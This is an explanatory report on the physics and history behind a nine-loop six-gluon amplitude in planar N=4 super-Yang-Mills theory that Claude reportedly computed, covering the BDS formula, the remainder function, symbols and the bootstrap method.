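# The nine-loop six-gluon amplitude that Claude computed in 2026

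## The theory, the six-gluon amplitude and what a loop is

Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, has computed the six-gluon scattering amplitude of planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops. Anthropic published the result on 25 September 2026. The previous record was eight loops, which Dixon and Liu (2023) reached in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*.

The theory is similar to the one that describes the strong nuclear force, but simpler. Its particles do not exist in nature, so no collider can test the nine-loop term. Theorists use it to learn how scattering calculations behave with more loops than they can calculate for real particles.

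### Gluons, helicities and amplitudes

Quantum theory gives a probability for each possible outcome of a particle collision. Physicists calculate that probability by squaring the magnitude of the scattering amplitude, a complex-valued function of the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles.

Gluons carry the strong force, much as photons carry electromagnetism. Unlike photons, which have no electric charge and barely affect one another, gluons carry the charge of their own force, called colour, so they scatter off one another directly. A six-gluon amplitude covers every process with six gluons in total, such as two that collide and four that emerge. Theorists usually label all six as outgoing, because an incoming gluon enters the formulas as an outgoing one with reversed momentum and helicity.

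Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion, and for a gluon it is either plus or minus. Six gluons therefore have 2⁶ = 64 possible helicity arrangements, most of which need no separate calculation. In N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory, the amplitude is zero at every loop order if all six helicities agree or only one differs, which is the case for 14 arrangements. The simplest nonzero amplitudes are called maximally helicity violating (MHV) and have two gluons of one helicity and four of the other. There are 30 of these arrangements, counting mirror images, and the same function of the momenta describes them all, apart from a simple factor that depends on which two gluons differ from the rest. Claude's nine-loop result is for the MHV amplitude. The other 20 arrangements, called next-to-MHV (NMHV), have three gluons of each helicity and are harder to calculate. *Six-Gluon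 Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory* (2019) took the MHV amplitude to seven loops but the NMHV amplitude only to six.

The rule about vanishing amplitudes has a recently discovered exception. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a preprint by OpenAI and physicists at four institutions on a class of gluon amplitudes that the field had long taken to be zero in the lowest approximation. These amplitudes turn out to be nonzero when the momenta satisfy a special "half-collinear" condition. This report concerns general momenta, for which the MHV amplitudes are still the simplest nonzero ones.

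### A simpler relative of QCD

Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954. One such theory, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), describes the strong force in the real world. In QCD, gluons interact with quarks and colour comes in three varieties. N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory also has gluons, but instead of quarks it has four kinds of gluino, which have half the gluon's spin, and six kinds of scalar, which have no spin. All of these particles are massless and carry colour in the way gluons do. "N=4" means that the theory has four supersymmetries, which are symmetries that exchange particles of different spin. Four is the most that a theory without gravity can have in four dimensions.

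In QCD the force grows stronger at low energy, which is why quarks stay locked inside protons. The N=4 theory has so much symmetry that its force has the same strength at every energy, and nothing like a proton exists in it.

Theorists simplify the theory further by taking the planar limit, in which the number of colours, N_c, goes to infinity while the product N_c g_YM² stays fixed. Here g_YM measures the strength of a single interaction. Only diagrams that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines contribute in this limit. It is a rough approximation for QCD, where N_c = 3. The planar N=4 theory has extra symmetries that are not visible at finite N_c, and most of the high-loop results depend on them.

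The theory doesn't describe the real world, but physicists study it partly for what a solvable theory can teach them. They call it the hydrogen atom of the 21st century, according to 韩 (2026), *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关*, an article in China Science Daily. Hydrogen was simple enough to solve, and people learned quantum mechanics from it. The planar N=4 theory may be the first interacting gauge theory in four dimensions that anyone solves completely. It is also the standard example of the AdS/CFT duality, a conjectured equivalence between a theory of particles without gravity and a theory with gravity in one more large dimension.

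The N=4 theory also has a more direct, though patchy, link to the real world. In the lowest approximation, its gluon amplitudes are identical to those of QCD. At higher orders, some terms in a QCD amplitude require many nested integrations (integrals of integrals) and others require few. For simple processes in the N=4 theory, only the terms with the maximum number appear, and they sometimes match the corresponding part of the QCD result. Dixon and Li (2026), in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, give the example of a Higgs boson coupling to gluons, where the match holds through two loops and, at three loops, for the part of the QCD result that dominates at large N_c. They also caution that the connection is not always precise, and nobody has derived it from first principles.

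### Loops and the coupling

Nobody can write down an interacting amplitude exactly from the equations of the theory. Physicists expand it in powers of the coupling, starting with the simplest approximation and adding corrections:

A = A⁽⁰⁾ + g² A⁽¹⁾ + g⁴ A⁽²⁾ + … + g¹⁸ A⁽⁹⁾ + …

with g² = N_c g_YM² / (4π)².

The term with g²ᴸ is called the L-loop term, after the closed loops in Feynman diagrams, which physicists draw to keep track of the contributions. Lines stand for particles and vertices for interactions, and each three-way vertex contributes one factor of g_YM. The simplest diagrams for six gluons branch like a tree and have four such vertices. Adding a closed loop requires two more vertices, which contribute a factor of g_YM². In a planar diagram, the loop also brings a factor of N_c from a sum over colours and an integral that typically yields 1/(4π)². Multiplied together, these factors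 give one power of g².

Loops are hard to compute because each one adds an integral. In a tree diagram, conservation of energy and momentum determines the momentum on every line. A closed loop leaves one momentum undetermined, and quantum mechanics requires an integral over all its possible values in four dimensions (one of energy and three of ordinary momentum). A nine-loop diagram for six gluons, built only from three-way vertices, has 22 vertices and a 36-dimensional integral. The loop number is the order of the quantum correction, not the number of times a particle runs around a circle.

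An example with actual numbers shows how small a ninth correction can be. The six-gluon amplitude is too complicated for this, but a closely related quantity, the cusp anomalous dimension, is a plain number at each loop order. It measures how severely amplitudes diverge when gluons of very low energy enter the calculation. Trnka (2026), in *Towards All-Loop Amplitudes From Negative Geometries*, gives its expansion as

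Γ(g) = 8g² − (8π²/3) g⁴ + (88π⁴/45) g⁶ − 16 (73π⁶/630 + 4ζ₃²) g⁸ + …

where ζ₃ ≈ 1.202 is the sum of 1/n³ over all positive whole numbers n. Take g = 0.1, so that g² = 0.01. The coefficients grow by factors of 3.3, 7.2 and 9.8 over the first four orders, with alternating signs, and Dixon and Li quote 16 as the factor they approach at very high order. If the factor stays between 10 and 16 for the five steps from the fourth order to the ninth, the ninth coefficient lies between roughly 190 million and 2 billion.

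| Loop order | Coefficient | Term at g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −26.3 | −0.00263 |
| 3 | 190.5 | 0.000190 |
| 4 | −1,875 | −0.0000187 |
| 9 (estimate) | 190 million to 2 billion | 0.0000000002 to 0.000000002 |

The ninth term is at least 40 million times smaller than the first, so no one computes it for numerical precision. At larger couplings the later terms are larger relative to the first, and once g² exceeds 1/16 the late terms grow with each loop instead of shrinking.

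The work grows with each added loop. The best count of it comes from four-gluon scattering in the same theory. *The Four-Point Correlator of Planar sYM at Twelve Loops* (Bourjaily, He and colleagues, 2025) counts the pieces that different methods require, before any integration. On-shell recursion builds an amplitude from amplitudes with fewer loops. A basis of master integrals uses more of the theory's symmetry, and the graphs in the last column, known as f-graphs, use still more.

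| Loops | Terms from recursion | Master integrals | f-graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 146 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 56,914 | 34 | 7 |
| 7 | 33,291,164 | 3,125 | 220 |
| 9 | 24,175,924,094 | 981,984 | 42,979 |
| 12 | 600,384,612,445,304 | 19,117,648,284 | 619,981,403 |

A better method extends the calculation by several loops before the growth makes further loops impractical. From eleven loops to twelve, all three counts rise by a factor of nearly 30.

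The finished answer also grows with each loop. Dixon and Liu note that the number of standard functions needed to write out the six-gluon amplitude grows about fivefold with each nested integration. Each loop adds two integrations, so the number grows by a factor of about 25 per loop. They estimate that the seven-loop amplitude has perhaps a billion terms, and by the same rule the nine-loop amplitude would have several hundred billion. Von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, announced the nine-loop result in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website. He writes that the size of the answer was part of the problem's appeal. He wanted a test that looked out of reach even though researchers knew in principle how to do it.

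### Why six gluons

In the planar N=4 theory, the four-gluon and five-gluon amplitudes contain almost nothing to discover, although four gluons would seem the natural place to start, since two go in and two come out.

Gluons have no mass, so a loop can contain gluons of almost zero energy, and the integrals over them diverge. Theorists control these divergences by calculating in 4 − 2ε dimensions and letting ε go to zero. The L-loop amplitude then diverges as 1/ε²ᴸ, but the logarithm of the full amplitude diverges only as 1/ε², with a coefficient that the cusp anomalous dimension determines. Theorists can therefore divide the amplitude by a standard factor that contains all the divergences. This leaves a finite function, which must contain any new information about how the gluons scatter.

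Dual conformal symmetry restricts what that finite function can depend on. Each gluon's momentum can be written as the difference between two points, p₁ = x₁ − x₂, p₂ = x₂ − x₃, and so on. Because the momenta add up to zero, the points are the corners of a closed polygon with one side per gluon. In the planar theory, the finite function does not change under conformal transformations of these corners. These include shifts, rotations, changes of scale and inversions, which turn the space inside out around a point.

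Under an inversion, the squared distance x₁₃² between corners 1 and 3 picks up one factor for each of the two corners. The factors cancel only in a ratio where every corner appears as often in the numerator as in the denominator. Neighbouring corners are no help in building one, because the squared distance between them is the squared momentum of a massless gluon, which is zero. The rest is counting:

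- With four gluons there are two usable distances, x₁₃² and x₂₄². Each corner appears in only one of them, so nothing can cancel.
- With five gluons there are five distances and five corners to balance, which again leaves no ratio.
- With six gluons there are nine distances and six corners to balance. Three independent ratios survive.

For four and five gluons, the finite function therefore depends on no variables, and the symmetry fixes the entire amplitude up to a few numbers at each loop order. This agrees with a formula that Zvi Bern, Lance Dixon and Vladimir Smirnov conjectured in 2005. Six gluons is the first case in which the function depends on variables and has to be found.

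Its three variables are the cross-ratios:

u = s₁₂ s₄₅ / (s₁₂₃ s₃₄₅)

v = s₂₃ s₅₆ / (s₂₃₄ s₄₅₆)

w = s₃₄ s₆₁ / (s₃₄₅ s₅₆₁)

Here s₁₂ = (p₁ + p₂)² is the relativistic square of the total momentum of gluons 1 and 2, and s₁₂₃ is the same for gluons 1, 2 and 3. In the polygon, s₁₂ is x₁₃² and s₁₂₃ is x₁₄². If every neighbouring pair has s = 1 in some unit and every neighbouring triple has s = 2, then u = v = w = 1/4. If all the momenta double, each s becomes four times as large and the cross-ratios do not change.

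The finite part of the MHV amplitude now takes the form

E(u, v, w) = 1 + g² E⁽¹⁾(u, v, w) + g⁴ E⁽²⁾(u, v, w) + …

and in the usual convention for dividing out the divergences, its one-loop term fits on a line:

E⁽¹⁾ = Li₂(1 − 1/u) + Li₂(1 − 1/v) + Li₂(1 − 1/w)

Li₂ is the dilogarithm, Li₂(z) = −∫₀ᶻ ln(1 − t) dt/t. At u = v = w = 1/4 the three terms add up to about −5.82, so at g = 0.1 the one-loop correction to E is −0.058. A logarithm is itself an integral, so a dilogarithm contains two nested integrations. More generally, the L-loop term consists of functions with 2L nested integrations, which physicists call polylogarithms of weight 2L. Knowing the amplitude at nine loops means knowing E⁽⁹⁾, a function of three variables with 18 nested integrations.

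### What the record counts

Bourjaily and colleagues went beyond nine loops in this theory, reaching 12 for four gluons. Their result is an integrand, the expression under the integral signs before integration. It is a rational function, one polynomial divided by another, of the external and loop momenta.

The team built the 12-loop integrand from f-graphs instead of Feynman diagrams. Each f-graph stands for a candidate rational function that treats all its points alike, and at 12 loops it has 16 points. The integrand is a sum of these candidates with 619,981,403 unknown coefficients. To find them, the team used a limit in which the divergence of the answer at one loop order depends on the answer one order lower. They took two triangles that share an edge, shrank them to leave a graph with one point fewer, and required the coefficients before and after to match. Applying this rule everywhere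 took about 22,200 core-hours and produced more than ten billion equations. Most of these were very short, and solving them took three days. An older rule that uses a single triangle determined the three remaining coefficients. Fewer than 6% of the coefficients are nonzero.

The coefficients also follow the kind of pattern theorists look for at high loop orders. From two loops on, the largest coefficient at each even order is, up to sign, a Catalan number, one of a sequence that is familiar from counting problems. The values are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, then 42 at twelve loops. The new data extended this pattern to a much wider family of graphs, and it would have been hard to guess from the first few orders.

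According to Bourjaily and colleagues, suitable limits of this one four-point function contain complete information about the integrands of amplitudes with any number of gluons. The difficult step is integrating them to get the amplitudes. With four gluons there is little reason to do it, since the only quantity of a measurable kind it yields is the cusp anomalous dimension, which theorists already have to every loop order. Niklas Beisert, Burkhard Eden and Matthias Staudacher found an equation for it in 2006 using integrability, a property of the planar theory that makes some quantities exactly solvable. With six gluons, integration has to produce a function of u, v and w rather than one number per loop order.

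Claude's nine-loop record is for the complete MHV function. According to 韩, a group under Song He at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has completed the symbols of both the MHV and NMHV amplitudes at nine and ten loops, at almost the same time as Claude's result. A symbol captures the essential structure of a polylogarithm but omits some of the information needed for the full function.

| Quantity | Loop order | Form of the result |
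|---|---|---|
| Cusp anomalous dimension | all | one number per order |
| Four-gluon integrand | 12 | rational function, not integrated |
| Six-gluon MHV and NMHV symbols | 10 | structure of the function |
| Six-gluon MHV amplitude | 9 | complete function of u, v, w |

Calculations outside this theory reach far fewer loops. Most amplitude calculations stop at two or three, as 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*. The closest counterpart in QCD is the two-loop six-gluon amplitude, the subject of *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD* (2026). The most precise predictions in particle physics go to five loops, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026). The best known is the electron's magnetic moment, a single number calculated to five loops in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons.

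## Two loops and a new way to write the answer, 2005 to 2010

In 2005, Bern, Dixon and Smirnov conjectured a formula, known as the BDS formula, for MHV amplitudes with any number of gluons at every loop order. It is correct for four and five gluons but fails for six from two loops on, where the missing piece is a function of u, v and w. The first exact expression for the two-loop function filled 17 pages. Within a year, another group used a tool called the symbol to reduce it to a few lines. Calculations at higher loops also depend on the symbol.

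### The BDS formula

The conjecture grew out of a pattern at two loops. In 2003 Anastasiou, Bern, Dixon and Kosower found that the two-loop four-gluon amplitude is half the square of the one-loop amplitude, plus a simple correction. If M⁽ᴸ⁾ is the L-loop term divided by the tree-level amplitude, then

M⁽²⁾(ε) = ½ [M⁽¹⁾(ε)]² + f⁽²⁾(ε) M⁽¹⁾(2ε) + C⁽²⁾

up to terms that vanish as ε goes to zero. Here M⁽¹⁾(2ε) is the one-loop amplitude with 2ε in place of ε, and f⁽²⁾ and C⁽²⁾ contain only constants such as π² and ζ₃. Half a square is also the third term of the exponential series, eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, so the relation suggested that the whole amplitude might be an exponential.

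Bern, Dixon and Smirnov (2005), in *Iteration of Planar Amplitudes in Maximally Supersymmetric Yang-Mills Theory at Three Loops*, tested the idea one loop higher. An exponential requires

M⁽³⁾(ε) = −⅓ [M⁽¹⁾(ε)]³ + M⁽¹⁾(ε) M⁽²⁾(ε) + f⁽³⁾(ε) M⁽¹⁾(3ε) + C⁽³⁾

and their three-loop four-gluon amplitude satisfied this. It was a demanding test. The one-loop amplitude diverges as 1/ε², so in its cube a term of order ε⁴ meets a factor of 1/ε⁴ and contributes to the finite answer. They therefore needed the one-loop amplitude to order ε⁴, and functions with up to six nested integrations had to cancel between the two sides.

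On this evidence they proposed, for n gluons and all loops,

Mₙ = exp { Σₗ aˡ [ f⁽ˡ⁾(ε) Mₙ⁽¹⁾(lε) + C⁽ˡ⁾ ] }

where the sum runs over l = 1, 2, 3, … and a = 2g² near four dimensions. The logarithm is easier to read:

ln Mₙ = divergent terms + ¼ Γ(g) Fₙ⁽¹⁾ + constants

Fₙ⁽¹⁾ is the finite part of the one-loop amplitude and Γ(g) is the cusp anomalous dimension. If the formula were right, the finite part of the full amplitude would depend on the momenta only through Fₙ⁽¹⁾, which theorists had known since the 1990s. Higher loops would change only the number in front of it and the constants, so there would be no separate nine-loop function to find.

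The BDS formula has the correct divergences and behaves correctly when two neighbouring gluons become parallel, where an n-gluon amplitude has to reduce to an amplitude with one gluon fewer. For four and five gluons, dual conformal symmetry guarantees that the formula is correct up to constants. That guarantee fails for six gluons, because the formula plus any function of u, v and w is equally consistent with the symmetry.

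### The failure at six gluons

Doubts about the BDS formula began in 2007, when Luis Alday and Juan Maldacena used the AdS/CFT duality to study amplitudes with a very large number of gluons at strong coupling. Their answer disagreed with the formula, though by less than 10%. Early in 2008, Bartels, Lipatov and Sabio Vera found a problem with the formula for six gluons at very high energies, starting at two loops.

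More evidence came from Wilson loops. A Wilson loop measures how the colour state of a charge changes, on average, as the charge travels around a closed path. For a polygon built from the gluon momenta, the Wilson loop appeared to equal the MHV amplitude, apart from divergences and some constants. James Drummond, Johannes Henn, Gregory Korchemsky and Emery Sokatchev calculated the Wilson loop for a hexagon at two loops, and the result did not match the BDS formula. Either the formula was wrong for six gluons or the Wilson loop did not equal the amplitude.

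Bern, Dixon and colleagues (2008), in *The Two-Loop Six-Gluon MHV Amplitude in Maximally Supersymmetric Yang-Mills Theory*, settled the question by calculating the amplitude itself. They built the integrand from products of tree amplitudes, which gave 15 different two-loop integrals, and evaluated the finite part numerically. Their main test point was u = v = w = 1/4, with s = −1 for every neighbouring pair of gluons and s = −2 for every neighbouring triple, negative values that keep the amplitude real.

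| Term in the two-loop amplitude | Direct calculation | BDS formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/ε⁴ | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1/ε² | −12.2457 | −12.2457 |
| 1/ε | −21.99 | −21.995 |
| finite | −20.853 ± 0.006 | −21.947 |

The table omits two of the integrals, which contribute equally to both columns within the numerical error. The divergent terms agree, but the finite terms differ by 1.0937 ± 0.0057. This difference is 5% of the total but about 190 times the estimated error.

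Physicists call this difference the remainder function. To all orders, its definition is

R₆ = ln M₆ − ln M₆ᴮᴰˢ = a² R₆⁽²⁾ + a³ R₆⁽³⁾ + …

The remainder function R₆ starts at two loops because the BDS formula takes the one-loop amplitude as its input. Bern and colleagues also evaluated R₆⁽²⁾ for a different set of momenta with the same cross-ratios and found 1.076 ± 0.022, which is consistent with R₆⁽²⁾ depending only on u, v and w. They found 5.21 ± 0.10 at u = v = w = 1/9 and −1.659 ± 0.014 at (u, v, w) = (0.547, 0.204, 0.881), so adding a constant could not correct the BDS formula.

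The equality with the Wilson loop still held. The Wilson loop has its own remainder, which should differ from the amplitude's by a constant, so the test is whether both remainders change by the same amount between two points. From u = v = w = 1/4 to (u, v, w) = (28/17, 16/5, 112/85), the amplitude's remainder changes by −4.7445 ± 0.0075 and the Wilson loop's by −4.7446. Drummond and his co-authors reported the same agreement in a parallel paper, *Hexagon Wilson loop = six-gluon MHV amplitude* (2008). A review, *Duality between Wilson loops and gluon amplitudes* (2009), describes the agreement as very strong evidence that the equality holds at every order in the coupling. The equality also made calculations easier, because the Wilson loop integrals are much simpler.

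### Seventeen pages, then a few lines

In *An Analytic Result for the Two-Loop Hexagon Wilson Loop in N=4 SYM*, Del Duca, Duhr and Smirnov (2009) found the first exact formula for R₆⁽²⁾. They calculated the Wilson loop instead of the amplitude and simplified the integrals by taking a high-energy limit. Although such a limit normally discards information, in this one u, v and w can still take any values, and the Wilson loop depends on them exactly as it does for general momenta. They took the limit six times, once for each cyclic relabelling of the gluons, after which no integral was more than threefold.

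The result was "far too long" for the article, so they supplied it as a computer file. At u = v = w = 1 it equals −π⁴/36, or about −2.706. *The Two-Loop Hexagon Wilson Loop in N=4 SYM* (2010), by the same authors, prints the whole expression in an appendix that starts on page 98. The length was not due to their method, since *On the two-loop hexagon Wilson loop remainder function in N=4 SYM* (2010) reports that another direct evaluation of the integrals gave an expression of comparable size.

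Goncharov, Spradlin and colleagues (2010), in *Classical Polylogarithms for Amplitudes and Wilson Loops*, replaced the 17 pages with this:

R₆⁽²⁾ = Σᵢ [ L₄(xᵢ⁺, xᵢ⁻) − ½ Li₄(1 − 1/uᵢ) ] − ⅛ [ Σᵢ Li₂(1 − 1/uᵢ) ]² + J⁴/24 + π²J²/12 + π⁴/72

The sums run over the three cross-ratios, u₁ = u, u₂ = v and u₃ = w. The remaining definitions are

xᵢ^± = uᵢ (u + v + w − 1 ± √Δ) / (2uvw), with Δ = (1 − u − v − w)² − 4uvw

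ℓₙ(x) = ½ [ Liₙ(x) − (−1)ⁿ Liₙ(1/x) ]

J = Σᵢ [ ℓ₁(xᵢ⁺) − ℓ₁(xᵢ⁻) ]

L₄(x⁺, x⁻) = P⁴/384 + S₄ − P S₃/2 + P² S₂/8 − P³ S₁/48

where P = ln(x⁺x⁻) and Sₙ = ℓₙ(x⁺) + ℓₙ(x⁻).

The formula can be checked by hand at u = v = w = 1/4. There Δ = 0, so every xᵢ^± equals −2 and J vanishes. The sum over i gives 3.9676, the squared term gives −4.2313 and the constant π⁴/72 is 1.3529. The total is 1.0892, which is within the error of the 2008 value, 1.0937.

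The new formula also makes it easy to see that exchanging any two of the cross-ratios u, v and w leaves the answer unchanged. It holds for all positive values of the cross-ratios, while the 17-page version required them to be less than 1. Goncharov and colleagues warn that it may no longer hold if standard identities are applied without care for branch cuts, the places where a logarithm or polylogarithm jumps from one value to another.

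R₆ and the function E(u, v, w) contain the same information. In the convention where E⁽¹⁾ is the sum of three dilogarithms, they satisfy ln E = R₆ + ⅛ Γ(g) E⁽¹⁾. At two loops this gives

E⁽²⁾ = 4R₆⁽²⁾ + ½ [E⁽¹⁾]² − (π²/3) E⁽¹⁾

The square cancels the squared term in R₆⁽²⁾, so E⁽²⁾ is simpler than the remainder in this respect. At u = v = w = 1/4, E⁽²⁾ is about 40.4. With g = 0.1, the two-loop correction to E is therefore 0.0040, compared with −0.058 at one loop.

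### Polylogarithms, letters and the symbol

The weight of a polylogarithm is its number of nested integrations, so a logarithm has weight 1. The classical polylogarithms start from Li₁(x) = −ln(1 − x), and each further one comes from another integration:

Liₖ(x) = ∫₀ˣ Liₖ₋₁(t) dt/t

The 17-page formula also needed a larger family, the Goncharov polylogarithms, in which each integration can have a different denominator:

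G(a₁, …, aₙ; z) = ∫₀ᶻ G(a₂, …, aₙ; t) dt/(t − a₁)

Constants also have weights, 1 for π and n for ζₙ. The weight of a product is the sum of its factors' weights, so every term in R₆⁽²⁾ has weight 4.

These functions satisfy a huge number of identities, and two expressions that look nothing alike can be equal. Differentiation is a way through this, because it undoes one integration at a time. If F has weight n, then

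dF = Σₛ Fˢ d ln s

Each s is a letter, a simple function of the variables, and each coefficient Fˢ is a polylogarithm of weight n − 1. Every Fˢ can be differentiated in the same way, and after n derivatives in total only numbers are left. The symbol is a record of the letters from these steps. Each choice of one letter per step gives a word, with the letter from the first derivative written last and the letters separated by ⊗. The number left at the end is the word's coefficient.

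Take F = ln x ln y, which has weight 2.

1. The product rule gives dF = ln y d ln x + ln x d ln y. The letters are x and y, with Fˣ = ln y and Fʸ = ln x.
2. Differentiating Fˣ = ln y gives the letter y with coefficient 1. This route contributes the word y ⊗ x.
3. Differentiating Fʸ = ln x gives the letter x with coefficient 1. This route contributes x ⊗ y.

The symbol of ln x ln y is therefore x ⊗ y + y ⊗ x.

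For the dilogarithm, F = Li₂(x), there is only one route.

1. The definition gives dF = −ln(1 − x) d ln x. The only letter is x, with Fˣ = −ln(1 − x).
2. Differentiating Fˣ gives the letter 1 − x with coefficient −1.

The symbol of Li₂(x) is −(1 − x) ⊗ x. Each further integration in Liₖ(x) adds another x at the end, so Li₃(x) has the symbol −(1 − x) ⊗ x ⊗ x.

Letters follow the rules of logarithms. A product splits into a sum, (ab) ⊗ c = a ⊗ c + b ⊗ c, and a power comes out in front as a coefficient. A constant factor drops out, because the derivative of its logarithm is zero. With these rules the term Li₂(1 − 1/u) in the one-loop amplitude has the symbol

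−(1/u) ⊗ (1 − 1/u) = u ⊗ (1 − u) − u ⊗ u

and E⁽¹⁾, the sum of three such terms, has six words.

At higher loops the six-gluon amplitude requires nine letters:

u, v, w, 1 − u, 1 − v, 1 − w, y_u, y_v, y_w

The last three letters, y_u, y_v and y_w, contain a square root. With z_± = ½ (u + v + w − 1 ± √Δ), y_u is (u − z₊)/(u − z₋), and replacing u with v or w in this fraction gives y_v or y_w. At L loops each word has 2L letters, so there are 9⁴ = 6,561 possible words at two loops and 9¹⁸, about 150 million billion, at nine, although most of them never appear.

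The symbol makes hidden identities visible. Consider Li₂(x) + Li₂(1 − x) + ln x ln(1 − x). Its symbol is

−(1 − x) ⊗ x − x ⊗ (1 − x) + x ⊗ (1 − x) + (1 − x) ⊗ x = 0

so the x-dependence cancels and the sum is a constant. Nobody needs to know the identity in advance.

Goncharov and colleagues applied this to the 17 pages. The long formula contained two families of square roots, and one family cancelled completely in the symbol. To remove the other, they wrote u, v and w in terms of six new variables z₁ to z₆, for example

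u = (z₂ − z₃)(z₅ − z₆) / [(z₂ − z₅)(z₃ − z₆)]

which turns Δ into a perfect square. The entries of the symbol then involve only the 15 differences between the new variables.

The symbol also had an unexpected symmetry under exchanges of its four positions. Logarithms and classical polylogarithms are always enough up to weight 3, but usually not at weight 4. A conjecture of Goncharov's implies that they are enough when the symbol has this symmetry. The team could therefore look for a short formula in these functions, and they built it in stages. Only products of two dilogarithms have a part in their symbol that changes sign both when the first two letters are swapped and when the last two are. The team matched that part first and subtracted it. They then matched the terms with one dilogarithm and two logarithms, then those with Li₄ and Li₃, and finally the products of four logarithms.

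### Symbol level and function level

The symbol of a function does not determine the function completely. The combination of dilogarithms with zero symbol equals π²/6. At x = 1/2, for example, its value is 2 × 0.5822 + 0.4805 = 1.6449, which matches π²/6. A constant such as π²/6 has derivative zero, so it contributes no words to the symbol. A constant multiplied by a function of lower weight, such as π² ln²x or ζ₃ ln x, also contributes no words. The symbol also contains no information about branch cuts.

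The terms π²J²/12 and π⁴/72 in R₆⁽²⁾ do not appear in its symbol, so someone who had only the symbol could get even the sign of the answer wrong. At u = v = w = 1/4, the formula without π⁴/72 gives −0.2637, and adding that constant raises the value to 1.0892.

Recovering these terms requires extra physical information. Goncharov and colleagues chose the branch cuts so that the remainder is real and smooth for all positive cross-ratios. They could determine the terms with π² and π⁴ by requiring that R₆⁽²⁾ vanish when two neighbouring gluons become parallel, which means R₆⁽²⁾(1 − u, u, 0) = 0. They could also determine these terms from known high-energy limits or from a numerical fit to the 17-page formula.

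Physicists say they know an amplitude "at symbol level" when they have all its words and coefficients, and "at function level" when they also have the constants that the symbol omits and can calculate the amplitude's value at any u, v and w. At weight 18, the omitted terms include π² times functions of weight 16, ζ₃ times functions of weight 15, and many similar products.

The distinction between the symbol and the function matters more from three loops on, where physicists had no long formula to simplify and used the bootstrap to construct one or the other directly. At eight loops, Dixon and Liu found the symbol first and then needed only a little more data to complete the function.

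## Three to seven loops by elimination, 2011 to 2019

From three loops on, physicists found the six-gluon amplitude by listing every function it could be and using its known properties to rule out all but one, instead of evaluating integrals. This method, called the bootstrap, raised the record for the MHV amplitude from two loops to seven. Claude used it for nine loops in 2026.

At L loops, the method has five steps:

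1. Choose the letters that may appear in the symbol.
2. Build every function of weight 2L that uses only those letters and follows certain rules about their order.
3. Write the amplitude as a sum of these functions, each multiplied by an unknown rational number. This trial answer is the ansatz.
4. Impose the amplitude's symmetries and its known behaviour in special limits. Each condition gives linear equations for the unknown numbers.
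5. Solve the equations. If only one solution is left, it is the amplitude.

Step 1 is the weak point, because nobody has proved that the chosen letters are enough. If a necessary letter were missing, the ansatz would not contain the true amplitude, and the equations would probably have no solution. In practice the conditions give more equations than are needed to fix the unknowns, so every successful calculation also tests the choice of letters.

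### The nine letters

The letters are the nine from the two-loop symbol: u, v, w, 1 − u, 1 − v, 1 − w, y_u, y_v and y_w. Dixon, Drummond and Henn (2011), in *Bootstrapping the three-loop hexagon*, assumed that these nine would be enough at higher loops. They had seen no others in the six-gluon integrals they knew. The number nine also follows from geometry. The variables z₁ to z₆, which remove the square root from the two-loop symbol, have 15 pairwise differences. Each variable stands for a point whose coordinates can be rescaled without moving it, and a letter must not change under any of the six rescalings. That leaves 15 − 6 = 9 independent combinations.

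Later papers mostly use an equivalent set. It keeps the three y letters and replaces the other six with

a = u/(vw), b = v/(uw), c = w/(uv)

m_u = (1 − u)/u, m_v = (1 − v)/v, m_w = (1 − w)/w

Letters combine like logarithms, so any word in one set can be rewritten in the other. The advantage of the new set appears when a is written in terms of the momenta:

a = s₁₂ s₄₅ s₂₃₄² / (s₂₃ s₃₄ s₅₆ s₆₁)

The only three-gluon quantity in a is s₂₃₄. In the same way, b contains only s₃₄₅ and c only s₁₂₃.

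### Rules for building functions

Most combinations of words are not the symbol of any function. Suppose a function F had the symbol u ⊗ v. Then dF = ln u d ln v, so ∂F/∂v = ln u / v and ∂F/∂u = 0. Differentiating the first by u gives 1/(uv), while differentiating the second by v gives 0. F cannot exist, because the order of differentiation should not matter. The requirement that these mixed derivatives agree is called integrability. The sum u ⊗ v + v ⊗ u satisfies it and is the symbol of ln u ln v. With nine letters there are 81 two-letter words, and integrability gives 26 equations, which leave 55 independent combinations. The same equations apply to every pair of neighbouring letters in a longer word.

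The first-entry condition restricts the first letter of a word. The function has a branch cut that begins where that letter is zero. An amplitude's branch cuts begin where a group of neighbouring gluons has just enough energy to turn into real particles. All the particles are massless, so this happens where s₁₂, s₁₂₃ or a similar quantity is zero. The first letter must therefore be u, v or w, or equivalently a, b or c. A word starting with 1 − u would give a branch cut beginning at u = 1, where no physical process begins.

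Othmar Steinmann derived the next rule in 1960 for quantum field theories in general. The jump in a function's value at a branch cut is its discontinuity. This is itself a function with branch cuts, so it can have its own discontinuity, called a double discontinuity. The discontinuity in s₂₃₄ comes from cutting the process in two with gluons 2, 3 and 4 on one side, and the discontinuity in s₃₄₅ comes from a cut with gluons 3, 4 and 5 on one side. These two cuts cross. The Steinmann relations state that an amplitude has no double discontinuity for cuts that cross.

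Taking a discontinuity removes the first letter of a word, so the relations restrict the first two letters. No word may begin with two different letters from a, b and c, such as a ⊗ b.

### The BDS-like normalisation

The Steinmann relations hold for the full amplitude, including its divergences. The bootstrap works with a finite function, and removing the divergences the wrong way spoils the relations, because a product of allowed functions can be forbidden. For example, ln a and ln b are both allowed, but their product has the symbol a ⊗ b + b ⊗ a, which is forbidden.

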